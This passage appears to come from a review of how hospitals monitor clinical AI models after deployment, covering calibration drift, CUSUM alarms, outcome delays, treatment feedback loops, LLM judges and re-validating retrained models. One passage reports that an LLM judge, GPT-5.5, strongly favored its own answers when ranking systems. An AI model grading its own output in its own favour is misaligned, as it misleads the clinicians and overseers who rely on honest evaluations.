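Clalit's case concerns one input. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed the performance of four whole systems at a large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months after deployment. All four had met their acceptance criteria before deployment, and nobody changed their parameters, inputs, thresholds or intended use during the follow-up. Together, the systems made about 1.8 million predictions in that time.

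The table gives three figures for each measure: at validation, in the first six months of use, and after that.

| System | What it predicts | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B | Sepsis, in the emergency department and wards | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
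| C | A diagnosis, in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
| D | A bad outcome within 30 days, from CT and MR scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

In System A, the AUROC hardly changed in the first six months, but the calibration slope had already dropped to 0.88, so anyone monitoring only the AUROC would have missed the problem. If Kopanitsa fitted the slope and intercept together, the later figures mean that a patient with a predicted risk of 50% had an actual risk of about 41%, while a patient with a predicted risk of 5% had an actual risk of about 8%. System B behaved in much the same way. But System D lost the most discrimination and the least calibration, so calibration doesn't always deteriorate first and most.

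A label shift can't explain what happened to System A. The share of patients who went to intensive care stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, which would move the intercept by only about 0.05 and leave the slope unchanged.

Kopanitsa then examined which other changes accompanied the falling slope. For each of the four systems, the analysis related the slope to several indicators, all on a common scale so that their coefficients can be compared. A more negative coefficient means a closer link with worsening calibration. Across the systems, the coefficients ranged from −0.21 to −0.42 for missing inputs, from −0.08 to −0.35 for late data, and from −0.19 to −0.37 for changes in the set of available inputs. Coefficients for shifts in patients' demographics were smaller, from −0.03 to −0.06, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

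The pattern held when Kopanitsa left out each system in turn. Together, the indicators of how data were produced explained 21% to 28% of the variation in the slope, compared with 5% to 7% for the indicators of who the patients were. In Systems A and B, the inputs that went missing most were those that depend on timing, such as recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and nurses' notes.

This is some of the most detailed evidence available on unchanged systems, but I would not rely on its exact numbers. It has one author and comes from one organization. The systems are anonymous, so nobody else can identify them or look for a software upgrade that might explain the decline. The study also left out systems that somebody had retrained or adjusted, which may be the ones whose owners were paying attention. If the regressions used monthly figures, as the main analysis did, each system supplied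 only about two dozen data points.

The results are also associations. Missing data could have caused the decline, but a busier hospital could have caused both. Kopanitsa also raises the possibility that the systems changed the outcomes they were predicting, which the analysis doesn't model. For example, System B might give a patient a high risk of sepsis, and a doctor who sees the alert might treat the patient early enough to prevent it. The record would then show a high predicted risk but no sepsis, so the model would appear to have overestimated the risk. Enough cases like this would pull the slope below 1. Systems A and B, which prompt staff to act, had the largest falls in slope, but they also depend most on up-to-the-minute data, so missing data could also explain those falls.

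One model can interfere with another in the same way. I.M. Matters (2023) reports a simulation with two models, one that predicted kidney injury and one that predicted death. The death model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity after the kidney model had been in use. In another scenario, each model reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

### Does every model get worse?

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, found that model quality declined over time in 91% of the cases they tested. A blog post by Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software, *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time*, applies that figure to machine-learning models in general, which is not what the study measured.

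They took 32 datasets and four standard types of model, which makes 128 pairs. For each pair they ran 20,000 simulated deployments. In each one, they trained the model on a year of data up to a random date t₀, waited a random number of days dT, and compared its error then with its error at the start:

relative error = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

A relative mean squared error (MSE) of 1 means the model's error is the same as when it was new, and a value of 2 means its error has doubled. In 91% of the 128 pairs, performance declined as the model aged.

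The datasets were an unusual mix: 15 concerned flight delays at US airports, 11 concerned stock prices, two concerned the weather in Basel, and four concerned how long patients waited for examinations at one hospital's outpatient facilities. None involved a diagnosis. Each dataset also counts four times, once for each type of model, so the 128 pairs are far from 128 independent cases. The 91% figure measures how often performance declined but doesn't show how large the declines were.

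The finding is still worth taking seriously because Vela and colleagues chose datasets without abrupt changes and models that started out well, and most pairs of model and dataset still showed a decline. On one dataset, however, a simple linear model stayed accurate throughout, while a neural network trained on the same data was accurate for a year and then got much worse. Some errors rose and fell with the seasons, so a model could recover without anyone changing it.

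Short-lived declines occur in hospitals too. Noori and colleagues logged 2.9 million predictions from a model that Mount Sinai in New York uses to predict which patients will miss their appointments. Its AUROC, already low at 0.646, dropped by up to 0.084 during severe weather. Retraining the model on stormy days would be a poor response to such a short-lived decline.

Some clinical models hold up for a while. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland in which models for predicting death stayed effective for more than a year before declining gradually. They also describe seven models for kidney injury that ranked patients about equally well for nine years, although their calibration drifted. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* describes a laboratory's system for finding leftover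 leukemia cells. Over six months in 2024, only 26 of 874 samples triggered an alert for unusual inputs, and most of those were isolated outliers. The laboratory defined drift as five or more samples deviating in the same direction on one day, which never happened. However, six months is a short period, and normal-looking inputs don't prove that the answers were right.

A stable average can also hide a decline in a smaller group. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023) compared each year's models with those from the year before. The older models' disadvantage was much larger in certain patient groups than in the whole population. Some of that difference is to be expected because the researchers searched for groups in which the models had become outdated, but the decline still matters for the patients in those groups.

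### Do foundation models last longer?

How a developer trains a model affects how quickly its performance declines. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compared several methods by training models on records from one US health system and testing them on records from another, Duke. After two years, a model trained on a single year's data had lost 11.5% of its performance, while a model trained with the paper's own method, which favors patterns that persist from year to year, had lost 2.64%. A third method lost only 1.77% over eight years, but it started with the poorest worst-case performance, so it may have declined slowly because it had learned little that could go out of date.

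Foundation models might keep performing well over time because they learn from far more patients than single-purpose models do. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues tested this with records from Stanford's hospitals in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (2023). They first trained a model to predict which medical codes would appear in a patient's record the next day, much as a language model predicts the next word. Then they froze it and used its summary of each patient as the input to a simple model for each of four tasks. For comparison, they built simple models whose input was the presence or absence of codes in the record. They trained the task models on admissions from 2009 to 2012 and tested them on later years, up to 2021.

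On the tasks where performance clearly fell, the foundation model lost an average of 3% of its AUROC after five to nine years, while the simpler approach lost 7%. The gap was widest for predicting admission to intensive care, where the losses were 3.3% and 8.0%. But the foundation model lost more when predicting whether a patient would return to the hospital within 30 days, 7.3% against 4.4%. Its calibration was sometimes better and sometimes worse than that of the simpler approach.

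Guo and colleagues suggest that the foundation model learns how diagnoses, tests and treatments relate to one another, and these relationships may change less than the link between a single code and an outcome. This explanation is plausible, but their data came from only one medical center. Their model also had only 42 million parameters, far fewer than the large language models behind newer medical products, so the result may not carry over to those models.

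*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) shows that general language models predict text best when it dates from near the years of their training data, and that they do worse as the gap widens, especially on later text. Predicting text is very different from treating patients, but *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* (2026) tests a task closer to clinical work. Its models learned to find neck fractures in radiology reports from 2017 and then read reports from 2018 to 2022. They were scored on F1, which combines how many of the fractures a model finds with how often it is right when it reports one. With the better of two training methods, a model with about four billion parameters averaged 0.893 and varied by about 6% between 90-day windows, while one with about a billion parameters averaged 0.750 and varied by about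 11%. The larger model was more accurate and steadier, but a hospital that checked it only in a single good quarter would still have overestimated its usual performance.

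## Detecting a decline after deployment

A hospital that monitors its model continuously can judge it on more than one good quarter of performance. But somebody has to decide what to record, what to compare it with, how big a difference should set off an alarm, and who will investigate alarms.

### What to record

A hospital's records usually show which blood tests a doctor ordered, but not what an AI model had predicted or which version of the model was running. Noori and colleagues designed a logging system, MedLog, to record this information. It creates a record with nine fields every time a model runs. Five are available at the start: a header with the time and identifiers, the model and its version, the person or program that called it, the patient, and the inputs. The software adds the other four as they arrive: internal material such as retrieved documents, the output that staff see,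 the outcome, and any feedback from users. Because MedLog makes the first entry before the model answers, a record exists even when the model crashes.

Such logs can get very large. To limit their size, a hospital can store pointers to its data instead of copies, and it can keep everything during a pilot or after a major update but only a sample at other times. However, a sample can miss problems that affect a small share of predictions. Mount Sinai's model for missed appointments predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. Only 2,122 of the 2.9 million logged predictions were for evening appointments. A 1% random sample would have included about 21 of them, and the problem could easily have gone unnoticed.

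### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Inputs are the easiest thing to monitor because they arrive with every case and can be checked without knowing the right answer. Clalit noticed its new LDH kit this way. X-rays are harder to compare than blood results because each image contains millions of numbers. *CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022) used a neural network to compress each chest X-ray into a short list of numbers. It compares recent images with an earlier reference set on those numbers, on details such as the patient's age, and on the diagnostic model's scores.

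Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, tested a successor monitor on all 90,581 chest X-ray studies from Massachusetts General Hospital between July 2019 and June 2021. The diagnostic model looked for nine findings. The monitor compared each 30-day window with the last three months of 2019, combined the differences into one number, and treated anything above 10 as drift. A shorter window would react faster, but it would be noisier because it would contain fewer images. The number rose sharply in mid-March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic reached Massachusetts, and stayed high for the remaining 15 months.

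But while the model became much less accurate at detecting enlarged hearts, from May 2020 it became more accurate at detecting lung opacity. Its accuracy for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, stayed within its usual wide range. Merkow and colleagues call a high reading a "sensitive but not specific" indicator of changes in performance. Once the alarm was on, it was also of little use for detecting new problems. If a scanner had developed a fault in September 2020, for example, the number would already have been above 10.

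A harmful change can also leave the inputs looking normal. Soin and colleagues assume that the relation between an image and the disease stays fixed, and their monitor can't detect a change in it. Suppose a hospital starts using a drug that halves the risk of kidney injury. Patients' blood results before treatment look the same as last year's, so a model that predicts kidney injury produces the same scores as before. Monitors on the inputs and outputs detect no change, although every predicted risk is now about twice the real one.

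Only outcomes show directly whether predictions have become less accurate. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* therefore proposes separate tests for the data and for performance. The performance test asks whether the decline exceeds a margin τ, which the hospital chooses in advance:

performance before − performance now > τ

The margin, meaning the smallest drop in performance that counts as a decline, matters when there is a lot of data. With millions of predictions, a drop of 0.002 in the AUROC could be statistically significant but make no difference to any patient.

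| Monitor | When data arrive | A harmless reason for an alarm | A harmful change it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | Different patients, whom the model handles well | The same inputs now carry a different risk |
| Outputs | At once | More patients really are ill | The scores look normal but are wrong |
| Outcomes | Hours to weeks later | Chance, or treatment that prevented the event | A decline in a group too small to measure |

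### When to sound the alarm

Suppose a hospital compares each week's errors with the normal level and raises an alarm whenever a normal week would have less than a 5% chance of producing so many. If nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. The hospital could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but then it would miss a slow decline, because each test uses only that week's data.

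The cumulative sum, or **CUSUM**, carries evidence forward from one week to the next. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954, and factories have long used it to check production. The rule is:

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + x(t) − k)

with an alarm when C exceeds h. Here x(t) is how much worse than normal week t was, measured in standard deviations of the ordinary weekly variation. The allowance k comes off every week, so ordinary ups and downs rarely add up to much. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a run of good weeks from building up credit that would hide a later decline.

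In this example k is 0.5, h is 4, and the model starts to decline in week 5:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.6 |

The alarm sounds in week 10, although no single week was as much as two standard deviations worse than normal. With h at 2.5 it would have sounded in week 7, but a lower limit also produces more false alarms. If the weekly figures are independent and follow a bell curve, the averages for k = 0.5 are roughly:

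| Limit h | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a decline of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 weeks (2.3 years) | 6.4 weeks |
| 4 | 336 weeks (6.5 years) | 8.4 weeks |
| 5 | 930 weeks (18 years) | 10.4 weeks |

Each step up in h adds two weeks of delay and makes false alarms nearly three times rarer. False alarms can still be frequent overall, because a hospital may run many charts for different models, inputs and groups of patients. With 100 independent charts and h at 4, it should expect a false alarm about every three weeks.

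Noori and colleagues used a CUSUM to track the gap between AUROC for men and for women in BEACON, the intensive care model in Bern, over successive 18-day periods. They set k at half a standard deviation and h at four. In early February 2026 the gap in predicting circulatory failure peaked at 0.311, and the CUSUM reached 0.231, just above its limit of 0.225, then fell back. Only 64 of the 212 patients were women, and the researchers think the spike probably came from small numbers of patients in individual periods.

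The baseline is another reason for doubt, because the researchers estimated the normal variation from just two periods. With bell-curve data, a standard deviation estimated from two values is less than half the true value more than a third of the time, which would make the alarm limit far too low. There may still be a real difference between the sexes, since the AUROC over the whole pilot was 0.87 for men and 0.81 for women. But a CUSUM measures change from the baseline, so it would not detect a gap that was there from the start.

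### Waiting for the outcome

A hospital can't score a prediction until it knows what happened to the patient. This label delay varied widely among the four systems that Kopanitsa followed:

| System | What it predicts | Typical wait for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 24–72 hours |
| B | Sepsis | 3–14 days |
| C | A diagnosis in specialist clinics | 2–8 weeks |
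| D | A bad outcome within 30 days | 7–30 days |

The wait for outcomes adds to the CUSUM's own delay. System C made roughly 1,000 predictions a week. If its outcomes took eight weeks to arrive and the CUSUM took another eight to reach its limit, the clinics would have received about 16,000 predictions from a declining model before the alarm.

Bad outcomes can also become known sooner than good ones. If a patient in System D has a complication on day 7, the hospital may know that day, but it can't count another patient as free of complications until day 30. Scoring each case as soon as its outcome is known would therefore overstate the complication rate among recent patients and could set off a false alarm. It is safer to wait until everyone in a group has reached day 30, though this makes the delay longer.

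While waiting for outcomes, a hospital can track missing and late inputs, which it can count as soon as the model runs. In Kopanitsa's data, these counts changed before or alongside the decline in calibration. Even if they changed only at the same time as the decline, the hospital would see the change weeks before it had the outcomes. Such a change can't show that the predictions are wrong, but it is a good reason to check them.

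Sometimes the correct answer is already on record but takes time to retrieve. For example, a radiologist's report may say whether a scan showed a bleed, but somebody has to read the report and enter the answer. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) describes using language models to extract these answers and check a triage tool already in use, because manual review takes too much expert time. The language models also make errors, so the hospital needs to check a sample by hand.

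### When a correct warning looks like a false alarm

Kopanitsa points out that when treatment prevents sepsis, a correct sepsis alert looks like a false alarm. More data and faster reporting would not solve this problem.

Suppose a model flags 20 patients as likely to develop sepsis, and ten of them would develop it without extra treatment. Half of the model's warnings are therefore correct. Doctors treat all 20 patients and prevent eight of the ten cases. Only two of the flagged patients are then recorded as having sepsis, so the model appears to be right only 10% of the time. Eight of its 18 apparent false alarms were correct warnings about patients whose sepsis was prevented by treatment.

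Now suppose the doctors lose faith in the model and treat only ten of the flagged patients, picked more or less at random. Five of those ten would have developed sepsis, and treatment prevents four cases. Among the ten untreated patients, all five cases occur. The records show six cases among the 20, so the model now appears to be right 30% of the time. Its measured performance has tripled even though the model hasn't changed and four more patients have had sepsis. The reverse can happen when a hospital adopts a good model. As doctors come to trust it, its measured performance falls, and a CUSUM on that figure may trigger an alarm.

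Scoring the model only on patients who didn't get the extra treatment is a partial remedy, because those patients mostly have low predicted risks. If doctors treat everyone the model flags, there are no untreated high-risk patients left to learn from.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show when monitoring only untreated patients can still work. They check whether the rate of bad outcomes has changed among untreated patients with the same predicted risk. This method works even if doctors start treating more high-risk patients, provided that one of two assumptions holds.

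One assumption, *conditional exchangeability*, is that among patients with the same predicted risk, the doctor's decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. The method can also account for other recorded facts that influence doctors. The assumption fails if doctors act on something that nobody records, such as a patient looking pale.

The other is *time-constant selection bias*, which allows doctors to use unrecorded information as long as its effect stays the same. Suppose that patients with a certain score have a true risk of 30% without treatment. Doctors treat the sickest of them, so only 20% of the untreated ones have a bad outcome. If that figure later rises to 28% and the ten-point gap hasn't changed, the true risk has also risen by eight points, to 38%. The hospital can detect this rise without knowing the size of the gap.

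This version of the CUSUM adds up the differences between each untreated patient's outcome and the prediction from earlier data. After each patient, the software simulates many histories in which nothing has changed and resets the alarm limit so that only a planned fraction of them cross it. These fractions add up to the false-alarm probability the hospital has chosen for the whole period, so frequent checking doesn't increase it. Statisticians call this way of dividing up the false-alarm probability "alpha spending".

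They tried the method on the records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. A model predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery, and patients counted as "treated" if they had received at least two anti-nausea drugs. The researchers trained the model on data up to May 2019, locked it, and replayed the later records as if they were monitoring the model live from mid-December 2019. The CUSUM began to climb in May 2020 and crossed its limit late that year.

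The alarm is plausible, because the pandemic changed which patients had surgery and the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. But the researchers had allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm over the monitoring period, which is high. They also assumed that, at a given predicted risk, the choice of drugs was unrelated to the patient's real risk. An anesthetist who gives extra drugs to patients who were sick after an earlier operation would violate that assumption, unless the model already took that history into account. The method also assumes outcomes are known immediately, so it doesn't account for label delay.

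Simulations in the same paper show where the method is weakest. The alarm came much later when the decline was concentrated among the highest-risk patients and doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, because the patients for whom the model was failing were missing from the data. If doctors also began to rely more on unrecorded information just as the model declined, the chance of detecting the decline fell by 30% in the worst case.

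Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared several ways of monitoring a simulated model that predicts whether a patient will return to the hospital within 30 days. Doctors could book a follow-up appointment within five days or discharge the patient without one. The researchers tested three standards for the model:

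- The share of its high-risk and low-risk predictions that are correct stays above a set level.
- The same holds within each of several groups of patients.
- Its predicted risks are not much more extreme than the true risks for any kind of patient.

Each standard was tested on data where doctors chose freely who got a follow-up appointment and on data where a random draw with known odds decided. Knowing the odds makes it possible to correct for differences between the patients who got a follow-up and those who didn't. For example, a patient who had a 20% chance of going home without a follow-up, and did, counts five times, to represent that patient and four similar patients who got one. The correction works only if every kind of patient has some chance of each option. When doctors choose freely, the hospital has to estimate the odds, and a very accurate model makes the correction harder because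 doctors follow it almost every time, which leaves some patients with almost no chance of one option.

A naive monitor that ignored the doctors' actions was the fastest to detect a decline that affected every patient, but among the slowest in some other cases. Of the methods that accounted for treatment, the third standard was consistently the most likely to detect a decline. Randomizing sped up detection when the decline affected patients who got a follow-up, but slowed it when the decline affected those who didn't.

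The third standard worked about as well without randomization, which is good news for hospitals. But it still relies on conditional exchangeability, and its alarms are harder to interpret because one may mean that the model was badly calibrated for some small group all along. These results also come from simulations in which the researchers knew the truth, and a real hospital could not check the exchangeability assumption from its own records.

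BEACON's logs show how hard it is to separate a model's effect from other influences. Noori and colleagues found that 74% of patients had a lactate test within four hours of an alarm, compared with 60% within four hours of a comparison time. After adjusting for the time since the last test, the rate of testing was 1.84 times as high after an alarm (hazard ratio, 95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62).

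The alarms may have prompted the tests, or doctors may have noticed the same deterioration and ordered the tests anyway. If the alarms did prompt the tests, they also changed the model's later inputs, because BEACON's scores depend on how old the last lactate result is. The logs came from the arm of a randomized trial in which staff saw the alarms, so comparing the two arms could help settle the question.

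### Who investigates

When an alarm shows that something has changed, somebody has to find out what. After the nausea model's alarm, a hospital would have had to determine whether the cause was the new drug routine, the different mix of patients or the effects of the virus itself, because each would call for a different response. Feng and colleagues recommend a dedicated quality team to investigate such changes.

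*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides the work between developers, who track drift and the system's stability, and the organizations using the product, which check that it is safe in their workflow. The division is reasonable, but it would have left a gap in Clalit's case, where the laboratory changed its LDH kit. An outside developer would not have known about the change, and a hospital using a model it had bought might not have known how much weight the model gave to LDH. Clalit could trace the problem because it ran both the model and the health service.

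*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for monitoring after deployment.

### Monitoring free text

Many newer products write text, such as a summary of a clinic visit. There is no single correct summary, so the hospital has no simple outcome to log. Input drift is also a weaker sign of decline for these products. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that developers didn't train general language models for one task on a defined group of patients, so a hospital can't assume that a change in its patients will make the model worse.

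Kellogg and colleagues suggest monitoring abilities that several products share. In a hypothetical hospital that uses one language model for discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions, staff occasionally report missing information in each, but too rarely to show a pattern. Pooling the reports makes a rare fault easier to detect because there are three times as many cases. It might reveal that the errors occur when the patient's record is very long, and one fix could then help all three products. But pooling could also hide a fault that affects only one product, and Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring.

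Clinicians can best check the text by comparing it with the original conversation or record, but there is far too much text to check in full. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports that one vendor's software drafts notes for more than a million visits a week. By the rule of three, even if a random sample of 300 notes had no dangerous omissions, 10,000 notes a week could still have them.

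Hospitals can use a second language model, often called a judge, to grade the first model's output against a list of criteria. Kellogg and colleagues propose that judges screen all output and that people review the cases they flag. Reviewing only flagged cases would not reveal what the judge misses, so clinicians also need to read a random sample of the notes it passed. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that they do so without seeing the judge's verdict.

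How well do judges agree with clinicians? Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies. In the 13 whose agreement rates they compared, judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. One study reported 80% agreement but a kappa of 0.59, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 51% agreement. Across ten studies, kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88. Measured agreement also depends on the reference standard. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

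A judge can also agree with clinicians on most notes and still be useless. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of 100 notes, five of them unsafe. One judge passes every note, and another catches all five unsafe notes but wrongly flags five safe ones. Both agree with the clinicians on 95 notes. Kappa distinguishes them, at 0 for the first and about 0.64 for the second, but it is simpler to count the unsafe notes each judge caught.

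In one evaluation of a pediatric advice system that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, automated judges asked for a pass or fail verdict passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. In another study, eight judge designs were good at detecting added or altered facts, but did little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed. Leaving out an instruction to go to the emergency room if chest pain returns would be an error of this kind. Detection partly recovered when the judge checked each fact in the conversation against the note, so how well a judge detects omissions depends partly on how the hospital sets it up.

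Language-model judges also do poorly at some comparisons between products. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared answers from four AI systems, mostly to questions that doctors had asked in practice. Three language models judged the same pairs of answers. They generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best, but not on the order of the rest. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and −1 the reverse, GPT-5.5 scored −0.20, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.27 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.47. GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers. Combining the judges didn't help, and gave a score of −0.07.

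I wouldn't read much into the exact figures. With only four systems, swapping two adjacent ones in the ranking changes the score on a criterion by a third, and newer models may judge better. The physicians themselves agreed with one another on 74% to 77% of repeated comparisons. The results are still evidence against letting a model grade its own output or assuming that models on a panel will cancel out one another's mistakes.

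A judge can also drift when its developer updates the underlying model or the hospital rewrites its instructions. In an audit of three commercial note-writing products, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital that saw such a jump on its monitoring chart might mistake it for a decline in the product.

To tell the two apart, the hospital can keep a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already graded and have the judge regrade them periodically. If its grades for these notes change, the judge has changed. If they stay the same while new notes get worse grades, the hospital should look at the product or at the visits it is summarizing.

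## Re-validating a model that has been retrained

A fixed set of graded notes works for checking a judge because the judge's task stays the same. A diagnostic model whose performance declined because its patients changed needs a different check. Its maker retrains it on recent patients and wants to test it on recent patients too, since they are the ones it will be used on. But the model and the test have then both changed, so a higher score may only mean that the test got easier.

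### A better model or an easier test?

Burgon and colleagues at the FDA propose three measures that help to separate the two explanations. Let S(model | data) be a model's score on a set of test data, using the AUROC or any other suitable measure. The first two measures are:

learning = S(new model | new data) − S(old model | new data)

potential = S(old model | old data) − S(old model | new data)

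Learning is how much better the new version does than the old one on the same test. Potential is how far the old version's score drops on the new data, which indicates how much there is to regain by adapting. Subtracting one from the other cancels the old model's score on the new data:

learning − potential = S(new model | new data) − S(old model | old data)

The right-hand side is the change in score that a maker would normally report. Burgon and colleagues give a toy case in which it rises from 0.6 to 0.8, for two opposite reasons:

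| Explanation | Old model, old data | Old model, new data | New model, new data | Learning | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test got easier | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |
| The model got better | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

In the first case the retraining achieved nothing. Makers can find this out only by running the old version on the new data, so they need to keep old versions in working order.

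The third measure, retention, is the new model's average score on all the earlier test sets, with more weight on recent ones. Each set's weight is proportional to e^(−0.5 × age), where age is how many steps it is behind the latest of these sets. With three earlier sets, the latest gets about half the weight, the next 31% and the oldest 19%.

Retention is easy to misread because a model that has forgotten nothing will still score low if the earlier test sets were hard. It makes sense to compare retention with the scores that earlier versions got on the same sets.

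### Adapting and forgetting

Burgon and colleagues tried the measures on chest X-rays from two public repositories. They treated each combination of repository and X-ray technique as a separate population. They trained a neural network to detect disease in one population, then retrained it four times as another population gradually replaced the first. Each round used 1,050 patients for training, 150 for tuning and 300 for testing, half of them with the disease. They repeated the whole experiment 25 times and averaged the results.

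When the whole network could change, learning kept pace with potential, and both the score and retention stayed fairly steady. In a second experiment, the researchers froze all but the last layer after the first version. Learning then fell short of potential in every round, so the score fell, as the equation above requires, while retention remained steady. The partly frozen network had kept its old abilities but couldn't adapt enough to the new patients.

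The third experiment moved through three populations in three rounds. The score was highest in round 2, when potential was lowest, so it was due more to easier test data than to retraining. In round 3, a new population was introduced and the score fell slightly, although learning jumped and retention rose. Someone looking only at the score would have wrongly rated the round 2 update above the round 3 update.

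This conflict between adapting and remembering is called the trade-off between *plasticity* and *stability*. When new training makes a model lose an old ability, researchers call it **catastrophic forgetting**. Guan and colleagues warn that the losses can involve rare conditions or particular groups of patients, and that they affect future patients who resemble the forgotten cases. Remedies include mixing old cases into the new training data, penalizing large changes to the parameters, and freezing important parts of the network, though freezing can have drawbacks, as the second X-ray experiment shows.

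How much forgetting to accept depends partly on how often the maker retrains the model. Burgon and colleagues suggest that a model retrained rarely, on large and varied data, can be allowed to adapt freely because each new dataset represents the patients the model will serve. A model retrained every week on the latest few hundred cases could shift with every temporary change in the data.

The measures are also less precise in practice than in a simulation with 25 repetitions, because a maker usually has only one new version and one new test set. With 150 sick patients and 150 healthy ones, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.05. Potential compares two groups of patients, so its margin is about 0.07 if the groups don't overlap. Learning is usually more precise because both versions are tested on the same patients.

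### Patients an average hides

The learning measure is an average over the test set, so it can be positive even when the new version is worse for some patients. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026), the patients for whom it is worse are those nobody has tested yet.

The researchers built models that predict, three hours after a patient reaches the emergency department, whether the hospital will admit them. The original model used triage information and vital signs. They then updated it in two ways, once by ordinary retraining on the same kinds of input and once by adding laboratory results, which about 83% of patients had by then. They compared the two updates on records from 78,475 visits, supposing that doctors would review the fifth of patients with the highest scores:

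| | Ordinary retraining | Adding laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.767 | 0.802 |
| Admitted patients on the list | 35.9% | 38.4% |
| Admitted patients without laboratory results on the list | 18.8% | 4.2% |

Each test set had about 889 admitted patients without laboratory results. The list included about 167 of them after ordinary retraining but only 38 after the update with laboratory data. At a second hospital, the share included fell from 22.6% to 4.9%.

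Most of the fall came from the model learning that patients without tests tend to be at lower risk. This is true on average, and the new scores were better calibrated for these patients. The ordinary retrained model predicted that 33.9% of them would be admitted and the update predicted 26.7%, while the actual figure was 22.7%. For every untested patient needing admission who lost a place on the list, about three more tested patients needing admission gained one. So the update isn't obviously bad. But an early alert may help most when nobody has examined the patient properly, and a hospital ought to weigh this trade-off when deciding whether to adopt the update.

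Keeping the old model's scores for untested patients didn't solve the problem, because tested patients' scores still moved past theirs. Reserving untested patients the same share of the list as before did solve it, bringing their figure back to 18.7% and lowering the overall figure only from 38.4% to 38.1%. Even then, untested Black patients who needed admission made the list less often than after ordinary retraining (11.7% against 14.2%), so a fix that helps a subgroup overall can still disadvantage a smaller group within it.

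A maker could check every important subgroup before releasing an update. What should count as passing? Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare two rules that sound alike. Let d be the measured change in a subgroup's score, σ its standard error, and ε the largest loss the maker will tolerate:

no harm detected: d + 1.645σ ≥ −ε

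shown to be no worse: d − 1.645σ ≥ −ε

Suppose the new version's true score in a subgroup is 0.20 lower, the tolerance is 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10. The first rule approves the update 56% of the time, and the second approves it less than 0.1% of the time. The first rule also gets easier to pass as the test gets smaller, because a noisier test is less likely to detect a decline. If a maker writes "we found no significant decline in any subgroup", the reason may only be that the subgroups were small.

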